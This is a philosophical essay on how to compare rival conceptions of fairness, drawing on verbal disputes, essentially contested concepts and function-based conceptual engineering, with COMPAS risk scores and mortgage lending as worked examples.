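An assessor can rank two conceptions of fairness only if both answer the same question. Suppose a regulator uses "fair" for equal access to credit and a bank uses it for prices that match risk. Each may be right about its own subject, in which case there is nothing to rank. The assessor therefore has to find out what the two sides disagree about. They could disagree about a fact, such as how many rejected applicants would have repaid. They could agree on every fact but use the word differently, or they could disagree about what the bank ought to do. More data may settle a disagreement about facts, and a definition may settle one about words, but neither will settle what the bank ought to do.

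### Taking away the disputed word

The philosopher William James told of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what one means by "go round". The man does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means getting behind it at some point. Once people distinguish these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

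Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. This can be hard to detect, since few people can define the words they use. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that requires no definitions:

1. Forbid the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the two sides still disagree, and which is part of what they were arguing about. Roughly, if they came to agree on this sentence, and were reasonable, they would agree on the original one too.
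3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the two sides can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

Astronomers who argued about whether Pluto is a planet could agree on its size and orbit but still disagree about whether astronomers should use words in the way most useful to science. Chalmers doesn't count that as a surviving disagreement, because it bears on Pluto only through the meaning of "planet".

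For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers's numbered names serve the same purpose. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2. They may then find that they disagree about which one moral responsibility requires, which is a better question than the one they started with. Or they may find that they disagree only about which one to call "freedom".

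The test is a rule of thumb, and the definition of a merely verbal dispute behind it is contested. Miller (2023), in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Common Ground*, bases a rival definition on what people in a conversation jointly take for granted, partly to deal with speakers who play devil's advocate. Verbal disputes can also matter in practice. If a contract promises "fair" treatment, a court may have to settle what the word covers before it can decide whether anyone broke the contract.

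### The COMPAS dispute without the word "fair"

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives figures detailed enough to try the test on. It counts a medium or high score as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
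| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The table's first two rates support ProPublica's complaint, and its last row supports Northpointe's answer that a higher-risk rating means about the same thing in both groups.

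Some of the dispute could still have been about facts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also distorted the predictive values, on which Northpointe's case depends. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it barely changes the evidence for ProPublica's complaint.

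Next, the assessor forbids "fair", "biased" and related words. Both sides can accept that COMPAS fails fairness-2 (equal error rates) and comes close to fairness-3 (predictive parity). They also agree on much of the explanation. ProPublica reports Northpointe's argument that an unbiased rule should be expected to produce a gap in error rates when groups have different score distributions. It replies that this is true but "not the whole story".

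"Misclassified" needs the same care as "fair". In that reply, ProPublica describes the 45 per cent as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS misclassified, but it is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest whom COMPAS rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants had no new arrest, so that gap is small and in the opposite direction. "Reoffend" also needs care, because the data record arrests. Two people could agree on every arrest but disagree about how many crimes the arrests reflect, particularly if they disagree about whom the police tend to arrest.

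Northpointe and ProPublica still disagree about whether the gap in false positive rates is a reason to change the score or the way courts use it. Northpointe thought it was not, and called the figures for wrong predictions of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge knows a defendant's rating but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how likely reoffending is given that rating. ProPublica answered from the position of the defendants, who bear the consequences of a wrong rating. The figures in the table can't settle this disagreement because it is about what courts owe to the people they judge.

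If the assessor also forbids "ought", "reason" and "owe", the two sides will have no words left in which to disagree. The usual rule would then count the dispute as verbal, but Chalmers makes an exception. A Kantian, who judges acts by the duties behind them, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results, may agree on every non-moral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. Chalmers thinks we have run out of vocabulary in such disputes, and he calls them "bedrock" because people cannot restate them in more basic terms. He also warns that people can seldom claim their dispute is bedrock. For example, two people who agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a "car" are disagreeing about a word.

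An assessor can ask each side what it would do differently if its view were accepted. ProPublica's readers might want courts to give less weight to a higher-risk rating, while Northpointe's customers would carry on as before, so the dispute has practical consequences. But replacing "fair" with "ought" can leave out part of someone's view. Someone may think courts ought to use COMPAS because judges would do worse without it, and also think Black defendants have a legitimate complaint about it. The assessor therefore has reason to ask both what the court should do and who has a complaint.

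### Concepts that people keep contesting

People may keep arguing about "fair" even after they see that they want different things from the word. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, observed this with words such as "democracy" and "work of art". Each party goes on insisting that the function the word has for it is the proper one, or the only important one. Gallie thought that many of these disputes were genuine even though no argument could resolve them, and that respectable arguments and evidence kept them going.

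He illustrated this with an invented sport, something like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling, which emphasizes speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters call their own team the champions, and they also want the other supporters to accept their view of what good bowling is.

According to Gallie, people use an essentially contested concept to credit something with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. The achievement is also open, meaning that new circumstances may unpredictably change what counts as achieving it. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, has some appreciation of their criteria, and uses the word against them.

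Fairness in lending fits this description quite well. To call a lender fair is to praise it. Fairness has several parts, such as consistent rules, access to credit and protection from ruinous loans, and people rank them differently. New practices, such as scoring people by how they use their phones, can raise questions that the old criteria did not cover.

Gallie also faced the objection that the supporters may only think they are watching one game. Perhaps one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and the supporters are using "champions" for two separate aims. He replied that the teams are contesting the same championship if each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of an exemplar, meaning a model team or tradition whose authority they all accept. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats this condition as the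 key to the theory, although other interpreters give it less weight.

Fairness has no obvious original example comparable to the founding team. In the dispute over COMPAS, the best candidate may be a fair trial. One side could stress that a fair trial protects the innocent, and the other that it gives evidence the same weight whoever the accused is. If two parties could not name any case that both regard as a model of fairness, that would be some reason to suspect that they were talking about different things.

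Gallie's argument is about the use of a word in general, and doesn't rule out agreement on what "fair" should mean in one bank's mortgage lending this year. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) points out that societies often reach such a working understanding through discussion, negotiation and voting, and then write it into law.

### Arguing about a word by using it

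Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that two people can really disagree about whether something is right even if they mean different things by "right". In their view, a disagreement is a conflict between attitudes, such as beliefs or plans, and people can convey such a conflict without literally stating it. Philosophers have often reasoned instead that real disagreement requires a shared meaning, because without one the two people would seem to be talking past each other.

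Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, define a metalinguistic negotiation as a dispute in which speakers use a word in conflicting ways to put forward views about how people should use that word. Suppose two people who know all about racehorses argue over whether a horse can be an athlete. Neither explicitly discusses the word "athlete", but each is pressing a view about what it should cover. If they were arguing about what English speakers actually mean by "athlete", the dispute would be descriptive, and a dictionary or a survey might help.

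Speakers sometimes accept a word's general meaning but argue about where to set a threshold, as when colleagues disagree about whether the office is cold. In other cases they argue about the general meaning itself. Both kinds of dispute arise over fairness. A bank and a regulator who compare approval rates may differ over whether women's rate must be 70 or 80 per cent of men's. If the bank would rather compare error rates, the two are negotiating about which quantity "fair" should refer to.

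People who argue about fairness would usually deny that they are arguing about a word. Plunkett and Sundell allow that one exchange can express several disagreements, and that the one about the word need not be the most important. They also usually claim only that their account is plausible for a given dispute. An assessor doesn't have to decide whether a dispute is about a word, and need only ask each side to restate its claim as a proposal, such as "in this bank's policy, 'fair' should mean equal approval rates among applicants who would repay", and to give its reasons. If the policy obliges the bank to withdraw any unfair model, those reasons will be about when to withdraw a model, so the argument is worth having even if it is partly about a word.

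### A shared starting point in place of a shared core

Rawls's distinction between concept and conception explains more simply how people with rival views of justice avoid talking past each other. In his account, they share the concept that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. The concept leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and every conception must fill in these details.

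Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, accepts that this works in simple cases. For example, people who disagree about who should have the vote can agree on what it is to have the vote. But he doubts that it works for many contested concepts, because people often disagree about the supposed core too. Theorists of freedom disagree even about its basic structure, such as whether "free" describes a person alone or relates the person to something else.

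Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some people think fairness always compares how one person or group fares with how another does. Others think an algorithm can be unfair to someone because it is inaccurate or obscure, regardless of how it treats anyone else. Suppose a score rated 45 per cent of harmless people in every group as higher risk. The equal false positive rates might satisfy people who hold the first view, but those who hold the second could say the score was unfair to everyone it misrated. A core definition of fairness that mentioned equal treatment would leave out the second view.

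Brun also objects that the picture is static. People often work out what a concept involves only while developing a theory, and may find that the concept they began with was ambiguous or inconsistent. A theorist who then states the shared core is proposing one. Some critics rejected the core that Rawls gave for justice, arguing that justice traditionally means giving each person their due. Brun thinks it is more charitable and more accurate to read Rawls as recommending a concept than as describing ordinary usage badly. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp may also be recommending a concept when they say that the main purpose of fairness is to promote harmony and trust. A critic who thinks that fairness sometimes requires stirring up conflict could reject that purpose along with the conception.

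The distinction between concepts and conceptions is still a handy way to sort the parts of an assessment, and Brun does not claim to have refuted it. But an assessor should not assume that it rests on a definition of fairness everyone accepts. Brun thinks people need only start from enough of the same commitments. They can then develop their views by reflective equilibrium, a method Nelson Goodman proposed for logic and Rawls applied to justice.

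Two assessors who used conceptual engineering to choose a conception of fairness in lending would first check that they have the same subject in mind. Brun borrows Carnap's standard that each should be able to predict how the other will use the word "fair" in most simple, ordinary cases. For example, both might say that it is unfair to refuse a woman a loan because she is a woman, but not unfair to refuse someone who has no means of repaying it. They need not agree about hard cases or have a definition.

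Next, they list their commitments, including judgements about cases and general claims, and note which are firm and which are tentative. They also state what they want the theory for, such as reviewing a bank's lending policy. Then they look for principles that account for these commitments. Suppose they try the principle that a lender is fair if it approves every group at the same rate. This conflicts with their firm conviction that it is unfair to push loans on people whom the loans would ruin. They can give up the conviction or change the principle, perhaps so that it compares only applicants who would repay. The new principle may conflict with another commitment, so they keep adjusting principles and commitments until the two agree.

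Agreement alone is too easy to reach, because one could adopt any theory and accept whatever follows from it. Brun therefore adds two requirements. The assessors must be able to explain why they gave up any of their initial commitments, and their principles must have the virtues a theory needs for its purpose, such as exactness, simplicity or ease of use. The resulting concept of fairness will probably differ from the original and replaces it for that purpose, so the method includes explication.

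*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes an argument of this kind. In ordinary hiring, we do not think that a lack of calibration shows unfair bias. It is hard to see why algorithms should be different, so we should stop treating calibration as necessary for algorithmic fairness. The argument shows that the two views are hard to hold together, but it does not by itself show which to give up. Someone more confident about calibration could revise their view of hiring instead.

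The method doesn't guarantee that the two assessors will reach the same conception. They may have different background beliefs or purposes, and Brun regards the resulting disagreements as fairly harmless once people notice the cause. But even with the same starting point and purpose, they may tackle conflicts in a different order or weigh simplicity against a commitment differently. Each may then have to admit that the other's view is equally justified. So the method can explain why two rival conceptions both count as conceptions of fairness, but it may leave the assessor with more than one.

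### When a revised concept changes the subject

The more freely people revise a concept, the more likely they are to stop answering the original question. P. F. Strawson made this objection to Carnap's method of explication in 1963. Strawson thought that anyone puzzled by an ordinary concept needs to understand that concept, and that an exact substitute would not help. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. A woman who asks whether the bank treated her fairly might likewise feel that a table of predictive values doesn't answer her question.

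A change of subject does no harm if nobody mistakes it for an answer to the old question. Brun mentions that botanists have their own definition of "berry", while everyone else still calls strawberries berries. A change of subject becomes a problem when the new concept keeps both the old word and the authority that word carried.

Cappelen replies in *Fixing Language* that a topic is coarser than the exact meaning of a word. Two people whose words have slightly different extensions can still be talking about the same thing, and we report them as having said the same thing. This reply is convincing for small changes. A bank that moves its threshold from 80 to 70 per cent has not obviously stopped talking about fairness, though it may have picked a worse standard.

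However, the reply is too permissive to serve as a test. We would also report that one person said the man went round the squirrel and the other denied it, although James showed that they had no real disagreement. So two people may not be answering the same question even if we would report them as discussing the same topic. Cappelen gives no independent rule for when a topic has changed, and an assessor who is unsure whether a definition still concerns fairness will probably be just as unsure whether it stays on topic.

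Haslanger and others judge whether rival conceptions answer the same question by looking at their function. In her 2000 paper on gender and race, Haslanger accepted that a revised definition can reasonably keep the old word if the word's central functions stay the same, for example if it still helps to explain the main things people used it to describe. An assessor can investigate whether those functions have stayed the same, and if they have, even a large revision can keep the word.

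But people who contest a concept often disagree about its function, as Gallie noticed, so the reply may only shift the dispute to what the function is. Sharing a function isn't enough, either. Suppose the function of "fair" is to help borrowers trust lenders. A concept that applied to any lender with a reassuring reputation might produce just as much trust, but it would be a concept of good public relations rather than of fairness. The function has to be specific enough to exclude such substitutes, and both sides must accept it.

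Brun's requirement about early commitments partly fills this gap. He imagines a theory on which a country is democratic if its government decides in the people's best interest. That might be a theory of beneficial government, but it leaves out the firm conviction that people in a democracy take some part in political decisions. Rawls similarly denied that giving to each according to their power to threaten others could be a principle of justice. One can revise a great deal, but a theory that leaves out the clearest cases without explanation is probably about something else. No single test is decisive, so it makes sense to check both the concept's function and the clear cases.

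### Signs that a conception of fairness has changed the subject

One warning sign that a definition of "fair" answers a different question is that people with a complaint could accept the bank's finding in full and still have the same complaint. Another is that a plainer word, such as "accurate", "profitable" or "popular", could replace "fair" in the definition without loss. A third is that the definition gives the wrong answer in a case that everyone found clear, and its defenders can only reply that this is how they have defined the word.

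The metric may also introduce the change. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that a metric should represent the intended idea of fairness consistently. It criticises a measure that is supposed to express equality but tolerates severe discrimination against people who make up a small enough share of the population.

Suppose a bank says that fairness means equal chances of approval for applicants who would repay. It approves 80 per cent of these applicants overall, but only 30 per cent of the refugees among them. The bank multiplies each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of all applicants, and calls the system fair if no result exceeds one percentage point. Refugees make up 1 per cent of applicants, so their gap of 50 points becomes 0.5, which is within the limit. If women make up half of applicants and their approval rate is 4 points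 below the overall rate, their result is 2 and the system fails. The test therefore gives more weight to a small disadvantage for women than to a severe one for refugees.

The bank might defend this by saying that fairness means keeping the total amount of inequality low. That is a coherent aim, and a regulator with a limited budget might share it. But if a refugee who would have repaid asks why people like her have so much less chance of a loan, this defense tells her only that there are few people like her. She could accept the bank's arithmetic and still have the same complaint. The bank may have a better reason for the weighting, since figures for small groups are unreliable and could raise false alarms. This is a problem with the evidence, and the bank can deal with it by reporting the uncertainty in each figure without changing what "fair" means.

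## Stating what the concept is for

To compare conceptions of fairness by how well they serve a purpose, an assessor first has to state the purpose. Many conceptual engineers agree that people should revise a concept in light of its function, which is roughly what having and using the concept does. They disagree about which of those effects count as its function. This matters because the effect that best explains why people talk about fairness may be one that nobody ought to want.

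### Why engineers look to function

Improving a concept requires some standard of what a good one is. Marchiori (2025), in *Conceptual affordances*, notes that philosophers have proposed a concept's function as the "normative compass" for improving it. The proposal is natural if concepts are tools. Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, points out that someone who didn't know what hammers are for could hardly say how to make a good one.

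In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) argues that precision and consistency aren't enough to justify adopting a concept outside fields such as logic. He borrows Wittgenstein's comparison that someone who asks for a bread knife won't be grateful for a razor blade just because it is sharper. For example, the ordinary concept of a person is vague, and some philosophers have proposed sharper ones. But few people would accept a sharper concept if it permitted killing infants in situations where the ordinary concept condemns it.

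Making concepts consistent can even do harm. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed to define liberty as a right that everyone holds equally, so that liberty and equality could not conflict. Bernard Williams replied that people care about liberty because they do not want to be in someone else's power, and that a new definition will not change this concern. People on the losing side of a just political decision may really have lost some liberty, and telling them that they have misunderstood the word does not help. Queloz concludes that the two concepts should conflict because the concerns behind them do. Similarly, a bank could remove the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity by defining "fair" as predictive parity alone. Its policy would be consistent, but good payers in the group with more mistaken refusals would still have the same complaint.

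### Cappelen's dilemma

Cappelen doubts that anyone can usefully state a concept's function. In a passage from *Fixing Language* that Haslanger (2020) quotes in *How Not to Change the Subject*, he says that the word "freedom" is useful because people can use it to talk about freedom, just as they can use "salmon" to talk about salmon. He adds that people also use "freedom" to promote freedom, undermine it or make fun of it, and he sees no limit to what else they might do with the word.

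An assessor of fairness would then struggle to say what the concept is for. The answer that it lets people talk about fairness is true but gives no reason to prefer one conception to another. There are too many more informative answers, because people use "fair" to complain about a refusal, end a quarrel, advertise a loan and teach children to take turns. Choosing one of these effects as the concept's function seems arbitrary.

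The philosopher Amie Thomasson replies that a single use does not create a function. Opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver does not make screwdrivers tin openers. Haslanger agrees, and adds that in social life words help to create what they describe, so people can also judge a word by what it makes possible. These replies weaken the dilemma but do not remove it, because an assessor still needs a principled way to separate a concept's function from its other effects. Philosophers have proposed at least four ways to do this.

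The differences between them are easier to see in a made-up town. For two hundred years, its lenders have called a loan fair if it suits the borrower's station in life. Merchants borrow large sums at low rates, and labourers borrow small sums at high rates. Most labourers accept that this is fair and seldom protest, which is the main reason each generation of lenders has taught the idea to the next. But labourers also use the word for their own ends. If a lender charges a labourer more than his neighbour, the labourer can call it unfair, and the lender usually gives way.

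### Functions from history

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Etiological accounts of function generalise this idea. Queloz quotes a definition that Mona Simion published in 2019. Applied to a concept, it says that the concept has the etiological function of producing an effect in a community if and only if three conditions hold:

- uses of the concept produced the effect in the past
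- the effect brought some benefit to the community or its ancestors
- this benefit helps to explain why the community has the concept now.

The benefit need not be biological. It could be moral or aesthetic, or it could be an increase in knowledge.

This account deals well with Cappelen's dilemma, because most effects of a concept don't help explain why it survived. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) reports research suggesting that fairness spread over generations because working together helped primates survive. If that is right, the etiological function of fairness in general may be to sustain cooperation. But the research concerns a sense of fairness that humans may share with other primates. The word "fair" in a lender's policy has its own history, so it may have a different function.

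In the town, talk of fair loans survived because it kept labourers quiet, which was good for the lending business. So the etiological function of "fair" there is to make people accept an unequal order. An engineer who wanted the concept to perform this function better would look for a definition that made people accept that order even more readily.

Queloz therefore calls engineering by past effects "structurally conservative". He allows that some of a concept's history may be recent and critical, in which case an engineer could build on the labourers' complaints, but nothing guarantees this. Past effects can also become irrelevant without being bad. Kazankov imagines a community that adopted the word "afterlife" to ease its fear of death. Its members lose this fear through therapy but keep the word, because they want to believe that good people will be rewarded. It would be odd to keep judging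 their idea of an afterlife by how well it eases the fear of death.

Simion and Kelp (2020), in *Conceptual Innovation, Function First*, do not require engineers to work from a concept's past. As Queloz describes their view, an engineer designs a function for a concept and succeeds if the concept spreads because it performs that function, which then becomes etiological. Queloz objects that an engineer can predict what will spread only by looking at what people care about now. Bueno, in *Conceptual engineering*, objects that their approach lacks a specific mechanism for producing new concepts. Even if Simion and Kelp can answer both objections, a concept may spread for bad reasons, as one did in the town.

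### Functions within systems

Haslanger prefers an approach from the philosopher Robert Cummins. In this approach, a concept has the system function of producing an effect if and only if it is part of a system and, by producing that effect, contributes to something the system does. For example, bees are pollinators in the system of growing corn and producers in the system of making honey. The investigator chooses the system according to what they want to explain, but what each part does in that system is a matter of fact.

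Haslanger uses marriage as an example, drawing on the economic historian Claudia Goldin's study of white women in the United States from 1870 to the early 1920s. Most of those who had jobs were unmarried and expected to stop working when they married, so they had little reason or opportunity to learn skills that would have raised their lifetime earnings. Relative to this system, marriage functioned to keep men and women in different jobs, whatever the couples thought they were doing. Kazankov reports that Thomasson takes language as the system and asks what language as a whole does for its speakers and how each word contributes.

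The town's concept of a fair loan has more than one system function. In the credit market as a whole, it helps to keep labourers from challenging merchants' privileges. In dealings between labourers and lenders, it limits what a lender can charge any one labourer. Both descriptions are correct, and the account does not determine which function to improve. Haslanger would probably criticise the concept for the first function. She thinks people can judge social systems on moral grounds, and that a concept which helps to sustain a bad system may need to change.

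This kind of diagnosis is also useful in real cases. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the formal study of algorithmic fairness can lead people to recommend reforms that uphold social hierarchies. If Green is right, a bank's fairness metric could have a system function that the bank's staff would deplore, and an assessor who looks only at what the staff intend would miss it.

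### Functions from concerns

Queloz starts from what people care about now. On his account, a concept has the concern-relative function of producing an effect if and only if:

- the concept's users have a present concern, such as a need, a desire or a project
- in favourable circumstances, using the concept produces the effect
- in favourable circumstances, the effect helps to satisfy the concern.

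Queloz counts only concerns that people would still endorse after critical reflection. A concern that someone would lose as soon as they learned how they had acquired it gives a concept no authority over them. A concept can have a concern-relative function before anybody has used it, so an engineer can design one for needs that no existing concept meets.

The labourers in the town don't want to pay more than they have to, and they would surely endorse this concern on reflection. For them, one function of "fair" is to expose overcharging. It is less clear that they would endorse their contentment with their station, because they might lose it if they discovered that lenders had encouraged it to keep them quiet. But if a lender still wants obedient labourers after careful reflection, the old concept serves this concern, so keeping labourers quiet is one of its functions for him. Queloz accepts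 that a concept can have authority for some people and not for others. He also stresses that serving a person's concern gives them only some reason to use a concept, and that more important concerns may outweigh this reason.

### Functions from good reasons

Sebastian Köhler and Herman Veluwenkamp, who is also one of the authors of the proposal about metrics, think the lender's wishes should not count in this way. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, define a normative function by two conditions. A concept has the normative function of producing an effect if and only if:

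- in a relevant range of circumstances, applying the concept produces the effect
- the concept's users have normative reason to use it because it does so.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, whether or not anyone recognises it. It may be moral, prudential, aesthetic or epistemic. The reason must support having the concept, not just using it on one occasion. If a concept has several normative functions, Köhler and Veluwenkamp think conceptual engineers should focus on the one people have the strongest reasons to want. They allow that functions may tie and that the most important one may differ between groups and periods.

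The townspeople have good reason to want a concept that exposes overcharging, but not one that persuades labourers to put up with it. Exposing overcharging is therefore a normative function of "fair". The town's own conception does this badly because it lets labourers compare themselves only with other labourers. This gives the town a reason to extend the comparison to merchants.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a similar case, in which a society's idea of justice mainly serves to punish marginalised groups. They suggest that the concept's normative function might be to correct the bias it helps to maintain. The risk is that an assessor will simply declare that the effect they approve of is the normative function. To avoid this, the assessor must show that using the concept produces the effect and say what reason people have to want it.

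### The authority problem

The four accounts differ partly because people want an idea of function to solve different problems. Queloz thinks the deepest of these is the authority problem, which is to show people why they have reason to adopt an engineered concept. The familiar reply to Strawson is that a revision stays on the subject if it keeps the concept's function. Queloz thinks this reply matters mainly because people want the new concept to serve the concerns that led them to use the old one.

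People can understand a concept without accepting its authority. Someone may know what the Sabbath requires without observing it. A loan officer can calculate the gap in false positive rates between women and men without seeing it as a reason to change any decision. If the bank adopts a conception of fairness that compares error rates, the officer can reasonably ask why anyone should think about lending in those terms. Replying that unequal error rates are unfair would not answer the question, because it assumes the conception the officer is asking about.

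Queloz would answer by pointing to one of the officer's own concerns. Perhaps the officer wants to avoid mistakes that fall mostly on one group, and will find them sooner by comparing error rates. If so, the officer has some reason to adopt the conception. An etiological function or a system function need not supply such a reason, because people may not care about the effects that kept a concept in use, or about the system.

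Köhler and Veluwenkamp distinguish two readings of the authority problem. On the reflective endorsement reading, the engineer must offer each person reasons they could accept, on reflection, from their own point of view. On the good reasons reading, the engineer must show that people have good reasons to adopt the concept, even if some of them could never recognize those reasons. Concern-relative functions suit the reflective endorsement reading, and normative functions suit the good reasons reading.

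### The marriage example

Köhler and Veluwenkamp defend the good reasons reading with the example of a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. There is decisive reason to include these couples, but doing so would serve none of the concerns of one group in the community and might even frustrate some. Reflection would not change this. On the reflective endorsement reading, the reformers cannot solve the authority problem for this group, because they can offer its members no reason the members could accept. Köhler and Veluwenkamp find it hard to see why the community should not reform the concept anyway.

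Köhler and Veluwenkamp think the case for the reform doesn't depend on whether the resisting group happens to want to live in peace with its neighbours. So they think it misses the point to reply that real people always have some concern, such as this one, to which a reformer could appeal. The objection that the group will never take up a new concept its members see no reason to adopt is about how to spread concepts. People often pick up concepts that serve none of their concerns, and even if this group did so, the question of why they ought to would remain.

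The example is persuasive if we grant that everyone has decisive reason to accept the reform. Whether we should depends on an old dispute about reasons. Internalists such as Bernard Williams hold that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it connects in some way with her own motives. On this view, the resisting group may have no reason to adopt the new concept, however strong other people's reasons are. Externalists hold that people can have reasons that don't connect with their motives.

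Köhler and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that if internalism is true, the concern-relative and normative accounts pick out the same effects as functions. They would still disagree with Queloz about what makes those effects worth engineering for. They reject internalism because it would let people with bad or perverse motives escape ordinary moral reasons simply by not caring about them. An internalist may answer that such people are cruel or dangerous, and that others may oppose them, without claiming that they have a reason they cannot see. The marriage example does not settle this dispute, because an internalist will not grant its starting point.

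Queloz need not rely on internalism, because he also appeals to respect for people's autonomy. Such respect might require reformers to offer reasons that others can accept, even if better reasons exist. Köhler and Veluwenkamp agree that offering such reasons is ethically preferable where possible, but they think a community can often show enough respect by deciding through a procedure that its members can accept. On Queloz's account, reformers can still call the other group's concept wrong and unjust while understanding why it makes sense to people with that group's concerns.

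The choice between the accounts affects how an assessor defends a function statement. Suppose a bank's shareholders care only about profit, and no amount of reflection would change that. On Queloz's account, fairness has a function for them only as far as it serves that concern. On Köhler and Veluwenkamp's account, fairness can have the function of protecting borrowers whatever the shareholders want, but the assessor then needs an argument that does not depend on the shareholders' agreement.

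Neither account makes function the only consideration. Köhler and Veluwenkamp compare the engineer to someone designing a kitchen knife. If the knife's most important function is cutting food, a sharper blade is better, but safety may count against the sharpest one. And nobody should make a knife from toxic material, however well it cuts. Similarly, a definition of fairness might perform its function well and still be a bad choice because loan officers could not apply it or because applying it would invade applicants' privacy.

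### Kazankov: what makes people keep a word

Kazankov objects that the normative account leaves no room for concepts with thoroughly bad functions. People have made tools for torture, and he thinks words can have equally objectionable purposes. If a function must be something people have good reason to want, we cannot say that a word's function was to oppress. The concern-relative account has a related problem. Many people once used the word "race" to try to track deep biological essences, which do not exist. They might have given up this aim on reflection, but it helps explain why they used the word.

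Kazankov therefore defines function by what motivates people to keep a word. For a particular group of users, a word has the function of producing certain effects if and only if:

- they are effects that the word has, could have or is supposed to have
- achieving them would help to satisfy the concerns that are central to the group's motivation for keeping the word, even if its members have never put this motivation into words.

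Kazankov requires that the concerns be central in order to answer Cappelen. People can use a ruler to measure things, mark a page or scrape off dust. Most would keep their rulers if dust no longer bothered them, but many would throw them away if they no longer needed to measure anything. He proposes to find a word's function in a similar way. An investigator first gathers evidence about how people use the word, what they care about and what circumstances they live in. For each concern the word seems to serve, the investigator then asks whether people would use the word much less if they no longer had that concern, or if they found that the word could not help with it.

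One way to test what the concept of fairness is for is to ask what would make people use the word "fair" less. Borrowers would probably use it much less if they no longer minded how lenders treated them, but not if banks stopped using it in advertisements. The test may also reveal that some people who demand a fair score want both equal error rates and predictive parity, which usually conflict. An assessor who discovers this should explain the conflict to them before offering any definition.

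Kazankov holds that a word's function usually includes picking out a property that meets certain requirements, and the further effects of picking it out. People may agree on the requirements but disagree about how to interpret or rank them. Most people expect money to be a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, yet economists disagree about whether bitcoin is money, partly because they give these roles different weights. Kazankov concludes that many apparent disagreements about a word's function are really about how to interpret or rank the requirements.

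This answer works well for words such as "money" but less well for fairness, because people may agree only on something as vague as treating others properly, and then Cappelen's dilemma applies again. Van de Poel, in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, warns that generic concepts have no clearly defined function, and fairness in general may be one of them. Fairness in mortgage lending is a more promising subject, because fewer people use the concept there, and for fewer purposes.

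Kazankov's account explains what people want from a word, while Köhler and Veluwenkamp's addresses whether they ought to want it. An assessor needs to know both, and can use Kazankov's test to find out what people do with "fair" before asking which of those uses they have good reason to keep.

### Writing a function statement

An assessor can combine these ideas in a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the users and the setting. For example, applicants, loan officers and the regulator might use "fair" when a bank decides on mortgages.
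2. List what the word does there. The framework that Mulligan and colleagues propose for sorting out rival conceptions suggests useful questions, such as what is not fair, what would be a clear example of fairness, and what harm comes from a lack of it. The list should also include effects that nobody mentions in interviews, such as discouraging complaints. To find these, the assessor can look at the word's history and its role in the institution.
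3. Ask which of these effects people would miss. If they would go on using the word just as much without an effect, it is probably not central.
4. Ask which effects people have good reason to want, and write down the reason and whose concerns it serves.
5. Put the result in one sentence that names the users, the effect and the reason for wanting it.
6. Try to break the sentence. Put a neighbouring concept in place of fairness and see whether the sentence is still true. Look for a conception that somebody actually defends and that the sentence would count against. Then imagine an unjust arrangement that produces the same effect.

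The fourth step may reveal effects that people would be better off without. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, lists four kinds of case that call for conceptual engineering: concepts that lead to paradoxes, concepts that fail at their function, concepts that people need for some new purpose, and concepts that serve a function we do not endorse. Each kind has its own measure of success. If a concept serves a bad function, success means interrupting the inferences and behaviour it leads to. An assessor who finds that "fair" mostly discourages complaints should therefore record this as an effect that the new conception must end.

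### Testing "harmony and trust"

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that fairness serves to guide how people deal with one another and to promote harmony and trust, but they do not defend this at length. Their statement is still more informative than Cappelen's trivial formula, because it names effects one could look for. It also rules out some conduct, such as openly giving the best loans to friends, because a lender who did so would soon lose everyone else's trust.

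The statement that fairness guides how people deal with one another and promotes harmony and trust would be just as true of politeness, honesty and keeping promises. It therefore leaves out whatever fairness does that politeness does not.

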